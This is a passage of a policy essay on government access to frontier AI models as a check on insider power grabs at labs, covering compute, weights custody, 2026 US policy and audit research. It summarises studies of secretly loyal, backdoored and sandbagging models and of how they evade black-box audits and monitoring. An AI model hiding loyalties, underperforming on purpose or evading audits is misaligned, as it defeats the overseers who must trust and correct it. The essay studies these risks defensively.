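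The most powerful permission is fine-tuning, which means training the model further. An agency might want to adapt a model to its classified systems, or retrain it to see whether hidden behaviour appears. Many everyday uses, such as analysing documents or repairing code, do not require fine-tuning. But without this permission, the government could not turn a general model into a specialist as an insider with it could.

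Equal permissions remove safeguards from the government's copy too. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules. A helpful-only model would not refuse unlawful orders from officials. Forethought suggests making such models available only through systems that record their use, or requiring several people to approve access. Both measures would slow an agency down, putting it at a disadvantage if a lab's executives had exempted themselves from the same checks. The measures would probably still be worthwhile as long as approvals took hours rather than weeks.

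### Computing power

Forethought warns that sharing a model does not end exclusive access if the computing power used to run it stays concentrated. It therefore recommends that no small group of executives have far more computing power for AI research than everyone else.

Suppose a lab runs 30,000 agents, Anthropic's figure from September 2026, and the government has enough chips to run 300 copies of the same model. Both want to search three million computer files for security flaws, and an agent takes an hour to check each file. The lab finishes in 100 hours, or about four days. The government needs 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. The lab is a hundred times as fast because it has a hundred times as many agents and this work is easy to divide among them.

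Numbers also matter when success is rare. Let *q* be the chance that one agent solves a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents solves it is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is one in 10,000, 300 agents have a 3% chance of at least one success and 30,000 agents have a 95% chance. If *q* is 5%, both groups are practically certain to succeed, so the extra 29,700 agents add almost nothing. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so their attempts are not fully independent and large numbers help less than the formula implies.

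Extra copies also help little when steps must happen in sequence. If 1% of a project must be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 300 agents finish it about 75 times as fast as one agent, and 30,000 agents about 100 times as fast. A lab with a hundredfold advantage in agents would therefore be only about a third faster. Extra agents also can't shorten the wait for a laboratory experiment, a factory delivery or a general's decision. A government whose countermeasures depend on a few such steps may not need many more chips, but one that has to inspect every system in its armed forces will.

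Redwood Research has observed that AI with a lot of inference compute can sometimes complete tasks that would take top experts months, if it can easily check whether it has succeeded. It does much worse when results are hard to check or the work needs new ideas. Hacking is easy to check, because an attempted break-in either works or fails, and many agents can try at once. Political strategy is much harder to check this way, so an insider with a hundred times as many agents would probably gain much more in a cyberattack than in planning how to win over a parliament.

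Such an attack need not be expensive. Redwood Research gave a 60% chance that, within six months of April 2026, the best AI could break into one of the ten most important consumer software targets, such as the Chrome browser, without human help. The estimate assumed a model that did not refuse requests, software carefully built around that model, and $1 million of inference compute per target. A government could easily afford that, but it might lack the capacity to search thousands of systems in the same week.

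A hundredfold disadvantage may also overstate the problem, because a lab's agents already have work to do. An executive who secretly diverted 1% of the lab's 30,000 agents would have 300, as many as the government, and one who diverted 10% would have 3,000. The government therefore needs enough computing power to match what insiders could secretly divert. That amount depends on how well the lab's staff and auditors monitor computing use. In an open confrontation, insiders would not need to hide and could use all the computing power they controlled.

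### Who runs the model

The government can use a model on the lab's computers or run its own copy of the weights. When the lab hosts the model, officials send it requests over a network, as customers do. Running its own copy requires the government to have chips and engineers, but makes it much less dependent on the lab day to day.

| | Lab hosts the model | Government holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
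| Recording use | The lab can usually see what officials ask | The government keeps the records and decides who sees them |
| Slowing it | The lab can limit requests or the number of copies | The lab cannot, but a shortage of government chips can |
| Degrading it | The lab can switch to a weaker version or add filters at any time | The lab can deliver a weaker version, but cannot alter it afterwards |
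| Cutting it off | The lab can do so at once | The lab can withhold updates, and the existing copy keeps working |
| Risk of theft | No further copy exists, but officials' accounts can leak | Thieves have a second site to attack |

Logging is a greater problem for the government than for an ordinary customer. If an agency used a lab's servers to investigate that lab's chief executive, the executive could learn from the logged questions what investigators suspected and which evidence they had. Technical barriers could keep most employees away from the logs, but the people under suspicion might be able to remove those barriers. However, the logs would also make it harder for officials to misuse the model unnoticed.

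Slowing or degrading a model would be harder to recognise than a complete cut-off. A lab might blame slow responses on overloaded chips, and an agency might not notice that it was getting answers from a slightly weaker version. The agency could send the same test questions regularly and look for a change, although a lab that recognised the questions could answer them properly and degrade its other answers.

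Hosted access can also end suddenly. Anthropic responded to the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions by withdrawing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from every user, including trusted partners. Two weeks later, the department allowed selected partners to have Mythos 5 again. An insider attempting a power grab could withdraw access in the same way, though nobody was attempting one in this case.

Holding the weights turns that sudden loss into a gradual one. Suppose the government is two months behind when a lab stops sending updates. Nothing changes on the first day, but four months later the government is six months behind. At the current pace of progress, the insiders' model can then do tasks about three times as long as the government's model can. Those four months could still be enough time to arrest the plotters or take control of the lab's data centres. At triple the current pace, the same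 six-month gap would let the insiders' model do tasks more than 20 times as long.

This independence requires another copy of the weights, which somebody could steal. Delaney and colleagues point out that the developer loses all control over stolen weights, so thieves can train away the safeguards and use the model however they like. With a helpful-only model, they would not need to do that training. If, for example, a lab and a government site each had a 5% chance per year of losing the weights, and the two risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

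The track records of the government and the AI labs don't settle which would keep model weights safer. A commentary in AI Frontiers cites a scale from the research institute RAND, on which level 1 keeps out hobbyists and level 5 could resist the world's most capable attackers. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2. The commentary argues that no company can match the government's expertise in defending against foreign states. But it also reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting body, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Keeping weights on an isolated government network would prevent a similar mistake from exposing them to the internet, but would also make the model slower to update and harder to connect to the systems it was meant to defend.

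As a compromise, the government could use the lab's servers in normal times and keep a sealed, encrypted copy of the weights for emergencies. Fewer people would handle that copy, so it would be easier to protect. The government would still need chips ready to run it, and a new copy whenever the lab's internal model improved. It would also have to practise starting the model, because otherwise it might discover during a coup that essential software was still at the lab.

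## How governments get access now, and how it can be refused or withdrawn

The access arrangements that the US government has made public are much looser than holding a sealed copy of a lab's weights. Labs voluntarily let agencies test some models shortly before release, and agencies buy others as any customer would. Several disputes in 2026 showed how easily this access can end. The Defense Department expelled Anthropic's models from its systems, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, and the White House asked labs to withhold new models from British testers.

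### From testing agreements to Executive Order 14409

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models for testing before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier lab or provide for telling the public about the tests.

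President Donald Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Earlier versions were tougher. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made vetting mandatory, and the draft that Trump walked away from in May would have given the government 90 days with a model. The version he signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers up to 30 days and works like this:

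1. Agencies build a set of classified tests of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A lab can ask officials whether a model still under development counts.
3. The lab gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release that model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
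4. The lab and the government choose those partners together.

Labs take part voluntarily, and under a further clause, agencies cannot use the scheme to require a licence or approval for a new model. The government must also accept conditions on how it handles what it receives, including protections against "insider risk". In context, this seems to mean officials who might leak or steal a lab's model, not the lab's own executives.

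The order left the details to a framework that agencies would design with the labs within 60 days. They finished it in August. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on 13 October. Conner calls the scheme a de facto licensing system and says it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

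The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much access the government has. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme could miss important models if big labs stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. By November, outsiders still had little information to check whether any of this had happened.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models as well. This would also make it harder for a lab's leaders to keep a dangerous model off the list, since at present they would have to mislead or win over only one agency.

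### Models that a lab does not plan to release

The 30 days count back from a planned release, so officials may not keep up with insiders. If a lab releases a model to trusted partners *T* days after first using it internally, where *T* is more than 30, and gives the government the full 30 days, officials get the model *T* − 30 days after the insiders.

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its partners did, so under the order's 30-day window officials could have had access only 12 days after staff did. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so officials would have waited about five months. The 90-day window in the earlier draft would have removed the first delay and cut the second to about three months. Neither window helps with an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2, because there is no release date to count back from.

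The order's provision on access refers to models that developers "plan to release", which suggests that labs aren't expected to hand over models they keep for internal use. The order mentions models under development only where it lets labs ask whether a model counts as covered, though someone could read this as an expectation that labs will hand over any covered model, released or not. The America First Policy Institute evidently took the narrower view, since it proposed extending the scheme to internal models. The unpublished framework may settle the matter, and a lab could always volunteer a model earlier.

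The tests also measure only cyber ability, so a model that was very good at political strategy or AI research could fall outside the scheme because it was mediocre at hacking. These skills usually improve together, but labs can separate them to some extent, as Anthropic did when it weakened Fable 5's cyber abilities.

In late August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models. If that includes internal models, it goes well beyond the order Trump signed. But this was only a statement of what the NSA wants, and the order gives the agency no power to compel access. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the scheme.

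### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the accord as a one-page voluntary promise by each company to adopt four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a review by its board (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

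None of the four layers gives a model to a government agency. They could still help against an insider power grab, because Forethought's list of people who should share access includes boards and auditors. But the accord's list of dangers covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission. It does not include an executive misusing a model that works as intended. Labs can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) notes about the firms that already evaluate models.

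Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* concludes that the accord seems to have no legal force.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due in early February 2027.

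On 9 October the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to a Reuters story, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump's announcement did not say what authority the task force had, so although the requirement sounds firmer than the accord, it is hard to tell what would happen to a lab that refused. Incident reports also describe things that have gone wrong, so a lab's staff might see nothing to report if its chief executive were secretly using an obedient model to plan a power grab.

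### Who can test models and who can work with them

The order mainly lets officials examine a model before others get it. Access to models for use in their work comes from a separate document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Trump signed it on 5 June, directing military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* says the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could bring in new models quickly.

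This is much closer to what the argument for government access requires, but the agencies are to get the models through partnerships with industry. So they cannot buy a lab's best internal model if the lab does not offer it to anyone.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling a model the military has deployed unless they have approval. This rule should discourage a lab from using access as leverage in an ordinary dispute. It would be a weaker deterrent during a coup, since people trying to seize a state are unlikely to worry about breaking a supply agreement.

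Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the security agencies depend on AI they did not design, cannot replicate and cannot easily give up. They therefore have no model of their own to use instead if the labs stop cooperating.

The table shows how the main bodies compare on paper.

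| Body | Testing before release | Working access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Under voluntary agreements with labs | The agreements are for testing |
| NSA | Under the executive order, for models it classes as covered | Under the memorandum, for models that labs supply |
| Rest of the Defense Department | Through the NSA, which belongs to it | Under the memorandum, but not to Anthropic's models |
| Civilian agencies | The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA help to run the scheme | As ordinary customers, with some help from CISA |
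| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, at each lab's discretion | Its arrangements with labs are for testing |

The order's provisions on model access give no specific role to the Justice Department, which would normally investigate and prosecute American executives. The order mentions the attorney general only as the prosecutor of people who use AI to break into computers or commit related crimes. The NSA, whose main work is foreign intelligence and the defence of government networks, would therefore have the model, while those who could arrest the plotters might not. The two could cooperate, but they would need to arrange it before a crisis.

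### Whether officials could make use of a model

CAISI has very little money for testing. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. When Redwood Research estimated how AI might break into major consumer software, it assumed $1 million of inference compute per target. At that rate, CAISI's whole annual budget would cover ten targets.

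CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, which led members of Congress to ask for an explanation in August. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

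Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry. A warning about an insider power grab would sooner reach people who can act on it, but a president friendly with the lab's leaders could bury it more easily.

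Money would not solve everything, because methods for testing AI agents are immature. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act in the real world. Older methods would check, for example, whether an agent had booked the right flight, but could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. An agency looking for signs that a model serves its maker would have the same difficulty, and someone might also have hidden those signs on purpose.

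The NSA is in a much stronger position. It has long experience of breaking into and defending computer networks, and it already works with classified systems, so it could probably put a capable model to use quickly if a lab gave it one. But its task under the order is to measure cyber ability. High scores on those tests would show that a model was dangerous, not whom it was loyal to.

*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, describes the UK AI Security Institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The institute has the money and experience that CAISSI lacks, but it belongs to a foreign government and has no legal authority over the American labs whose models it tests.

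### How the Defense Department lost Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified US government networks, and it held a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. The two had a dispute over what the military could use Claude for.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's own account from a court filing. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy. That September it insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

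The department would not accept them. On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that in early March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Contractors could no longer use them in work for the department either. Claude remained available to other federal agencies, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

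Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of them in different courts, with opposite results. One law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under that law, ruling that it does not cover a company that enforces its contract terms in good faith. The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the department's use of that law by two votes to one. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive is irrelevant.

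The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

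Either side could end the arrangement, but neither could dictate its terms. When Anthropic refused some uses of Claude, the department punished it and stopped being a customer, but did not get an unrestricted Claude. The armed forces were left without the models of one of the few frontier labs. If Anthropic's leaders ever attempted a power grab, the military would have to rely on another lab's AI to oppose them. That could work if the other lab was not far behind and its leaders were not involved.

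The appeals court's reading of the law could help against secret loyalties. The statute's wording fits a loyalty that a lab hid in a model much better than it fits restrictions that Anthropic announced openly, so the department could expel a supplier that planted such a loyalty, but only after discovering it. The same reading lets the department drop a model for refusing certain orders, which is worrying if the officials giving those orders are abusing their power.

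### The export controls of June 2026

The Defense Department had given up its own access. The government could also take a model away from others. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

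The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the government said this gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that similar tricks worked on other companies' public models.

About two weeks later, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the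 government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards and releases for these and future models.

Officials therefore needed only hours to cut a lab off from its customers, which is a real power over a company that depends on sales. That power is less useful against insiders, because for 18 days Americans at Anthropic could still lawfully use two models that the company's foreign staff and its customers could not. If more than half of the researchers at top labs are foreign nationals, as the America First Policy Institute found, an order like this shuts out many of the colleagues who might notice an executive's wrongdoing. Any federal agency using the models as an ordinary customer would also have lost access.

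Export controls can stop a lab from passing a model to someone else, but they do not make it give the model to the government. Federal purchasing law similarly lets an agency reject a supplier but does not require the supplier to sell.

These powers may be most useful to the government in bargaining. A lab that has seen a competitor lose its customers overnight has a good reason to join a "voluntary" scheme. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials could use the same pressure to ask for internal models. But Lutnick's letter concerned security and releases, so even under pressure Anthropic does not appear to have promised access to models it keeps internal.

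Such pressure is open to abuse. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warning that government influence over which firms get early access could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern is not only theoretical, given the Anthropic dispute.

### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute gets models because labs choose to share them. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, the newest model in Anthropic's Mythos line. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined to submit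 a model twice within a month.

Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to protect US systems before its partners received the models. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, however, and said it still had early access to some of the most capable models.

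On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request within weeks and that labs could again give the institute early access. Reuters relayed the report in a story carried by the Straits Times, and added that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to questions.

Anthropic appears to have complied even though it received only a request. This is a serious weakness in any plan that uses foreign governments as a check. The friendly foreign governments on Forethought's list would matter most if an American president were working with a lab's leaders, because those governments do not answer to him. But the president could then ask the lab to end their access, and its leaders would have their own reasons to agree.

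The UK could partly protect itself by holding copies of weights or making firmer agreements while relations are good, but American labs might not be free to offer such terms. Conner's question about whether the unpublished framework bars them from sharing models with foreign governments was still open two days after the Telegraph reported the reversal.

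## Detection: what a government could find with the lab's own models

Even access that no lab or president could withdraw would help only if officials found something with it. Detection depends less than matching or deterrence on the government having models as capable as the lab's. But investigators need evidence to examine, and much of the evidence that would reveal a plot is outside the model.

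### What there is to detect

Insiders preparing to seize power could leave four kinds of trace: capabilities the lab has not disclosed, a secret loyalty in a model, computing power that no known project explains, and break-ins into state systems. An agency could use AI to look for each.

| Target | What goes in | What the model does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capabilities | Hard tasks in hacking, planning or AI research | Attempts them, with the lab's own tools if the agency has those | An estimate of what insiders can do |
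| Secret loyalties | Thousands of varied conversations, some of which offer a chance to favour a particular person | Answers, while a second model reads the answers | Suspicious answers for people to check |
| Unexplained computing | Records of the jobs on the lab's chips, and a list of its declared projects | Matches each job to a project | Jobs that nobody has explained |
| Intrusions | Network records and software from government systems | Looks for signs of a break-in and for flaws that would allow one | Alerts, and flaws to repair |

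When investigators look for hidden capabilities or loyalties, they are examining the lab's model itself, so they need the version that the insiders use. When they look for missing computing power or break-ins, the model is only a tool, so any capable model would do, and one from a different lab would be safer. The insiders' model could still help detect break-ins. An agency could have it attack a replica of a government network, note which routes it tries, and check the real network for signs that someone has used them.

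Access to a model is often not enough to detect wrongdoing, such as the secret diversion of computing power. If an executive diverted 1% of a lab's agents and the ordinary workload varied by 5% from day to day, nobody would notice the diversion in the overall figures. Investigators would need a record of who started each job and why. Even the best model could not produce that record, and the people under suspicion might control it.

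### What other access adds

An agency that can run the model and read its answers might discover abilities that the lab has not mentioned and, with luck, a secret loyalty. It would not learn whether the lab has a better model, who has been using the lab's models, or what those users asked for.

Forethought therefore wants auditors to have far more access. For an alignment audit, which checks whether a model has hidden objectives, it asks labs to share the model's internals and training data. Ideally, labs would also share the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to both, and other relevant logs. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which auditors could spot more easily with complete records than with only the finished model. If a lab will not show outsiders this much, Forethought's second choice is for an internal team to audit with full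 access while outsiders check what they can. That would work less well against a chief executive, because the internal team works for them.

Usage logs can reveal intentions. If an executive asks a model how to take over a military network, the request is incriminating whatever the model replies. Forethought also suggests configuring models to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, which it calls AI whistleblowing. This might catch a careless plotter, but an insider could use a helpful-only model without that training, and a secretly loyal model would presumably not report the person it served.

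Lab employees are the remaining source of information. Forethought wants them to have secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, as a backup if other kinds of transparency fail. Employees can report things no auditor thought to test for, such as a colleague's odd request or a team that has stopped explaining its work.

### Experiments on finding a planted objective

Researchers test auditing methods by giving a model a secret and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams with different access to the model tried to discover it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four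 teams found the objective. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that read the model's internal activity could recover it, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

That is encouraging, but it was one model with one secret, and human teams cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. To make the test repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them all not to confess. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation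 succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another AI model to write many different opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

Tools for reading or altering a model's internal activity gave the agent limited help. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them, partly because it chased false leads.

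The agent's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its secret. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A capable insider would have no reason to choose a method that made the secret easier to find, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to a real investigation.

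One of the 14 behaviours is close to what a government would be looking for. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. When another tool had the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An investigator can therefore sometimes find this sort of favouritism without knowing in advance whom the model favours.

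All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so these success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a model without one. A real agency would also have to follow up ten guesses per investigation, most of them wrong. But the rates may understate what is possible, because Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good tools. In two-thirds of the investigations that offered the plain text-completion tool, the agent never tried it.

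### Looking for a loyalty to one person

Lamerton and Roger studied a case closer to a coup. They trained small open-weight models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only under certain conditions. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met those conditions and in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

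They then audited the models by questioning them in five ways, with varying amounts of prior knowledge. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew the conditions that set it off. With the name, the best method succeeded in up to 17% of attempts, and several methods still never succeeded. An automated auditing agent did no better. Without the name, its scores for the loyal models were about the same as for unmodified ones.

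A government investigating a lab would have the advantage of a short list of likely beneficiaries. Suppose an agency tests every combination of person and triggering condition, with 20 conversations each. For ten senior executives and 1,000 possible conditions, it needs 200,000 conversations, which is a lot but feasible. If the beneficiary could be any of a million people, it needs 20 billion. In one of Lamerton and Roger's checks, auditors who knew the conditions drew out loyal behaviour in 18% of responses when they used the right politician's name, and in 4% to 8% when they substituted any of four others. An agency could look for the same kind of difference between a chief executive and other people.

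Such comparisons are essential because a loyal-looking answer is weak evidence by itself. When auditors had both the name and the conditions, the smallest untouched model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, still gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the automated agent's tests.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyalty examples with ordinary conversations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one was. When these planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven top-rated conversations were planted. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was. A sample of 100 would contain roughly 12, 6 and 3 planted conversations respectively, so Haiku gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them.

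These numbers are very small, and a real lab's training data is far larger and could contain a much lower share of planted examples. Lamerton and Roger also warn that someone could design training data to evade this kind of monitoring. But a single confirmed example, which a person can read and judge, would be enough to start an investigation. The type of access a government has matters a great deal here, because an agency in this experiment would have learned almost nothing from using the finished model but would have got a lead from reading its training data.

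### Looking for a model that underperforms

Sandbagging is a separate problem, because a model that hides its abilities may have no visible preference for anyone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run at the UK AI Security Institute with partners from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which. It classified only one of the five correctly, when tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. It missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging.

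The honest models had harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which helped mislead the investigators. Measuring the models' internal activity worked better than reading their answers, but the oddities sometimes caused errors there too.

The investigators then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct example of the task restored a sandbagging model to full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

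Taylor and colleagues therefore found it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove it. This helps a government that mainly wants a working model, but makes it harder to gather evidence against a lab's leaders. It also makes permission to fine-tune a model much more valuable, since an agency would need to fine-tune the model to remove the sandbagging.

The remedy might work less well on the abilities that matter most in a power grab. The investigators took their correct examples from a stronger model, and the government would have no such model if the insiders' were the strongest in existence. The government could still supply correct answers for tasks that are easy to check, such as breaking into a test network, but it would struggle to do so for political strategy, where nobody can say with confidence what the best answer is.

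### What testing cannot rule out

Testing from outside has a limit that more effort can only push back. Let *p* be the share of test conversations in which a hidden behaviour would appear. If the tests are independent, the chance that *k* of them all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, an auditor needs about 3/*p* tests, where *p* is the probability that it appears in a given conversation. That is about 3,000 tests if it appears in one conversation in a thousand, and about three billion if it appears in one in a billion.

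A backdoor, which is a behaviour triggered only by a secret code, can be rarer still. A random 20-digit code has 10^20 possible values, and an agency that tried a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Clean test results are therefore very weak evidence that a model has no such backdoor.

Someone who can look inside the model or read its training data doesn't have to guess the code, so this limit doesn't apply to them. But no known method can certify that a large model is free of hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which simple measurements of internal activity detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a particular signal. It is not known whether this would work on a model trained to resist detection.

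Plotters face a trade-off too. A loyalty activated by a code is hard to find but has no effect until someone delivers the code. If the model must instead detect opportunities to act in many different situations, the loyalty is more likely to show up in tests. It may also leave more evidence, since Lamerton and Roger needed many times more training examples for their conditional loyalty than for a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase.

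### When the borrowed model may be loyal to the suspects

An agency that uses a lab's model to investigate the lab is relying on a tool the suspects made. If the model is secretly loyal to them, it could underperform or overlook evidence, and overlooked evidence would be especially hard to notice. Suppose the agency asks it to check 10,000 computing jobs, ten of which belong to the plot. If the model reports nothing unusual about those ten, its report will look exactly like an accurate one.

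The agency could plant some suspicious records and see whether the model flags them. This would catch a model that was careless or generally unhelpful, but it might miss one that covered up only for a particular person. Lamerton and Roger's results show that training can make a model's loyalty very selective.

A better precaution is to have a rival lab's model do the checking. Anthropic's executives have no obvious way to plant a loyalty in OpenAI's models, and vice versa, so one company's model can examine the training data of the other's, test its behaviour and repeat its work. People can investigate where the two models disagree. This is also a reason for the government to have working access to several labs' models, even if one is clearly the best.

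More checkers help only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rival model has a chance *q* of missing a planted loyalty, and there is also a chance *c* that all of them share a blind spot. With *m* models, the chance that every one misses it is

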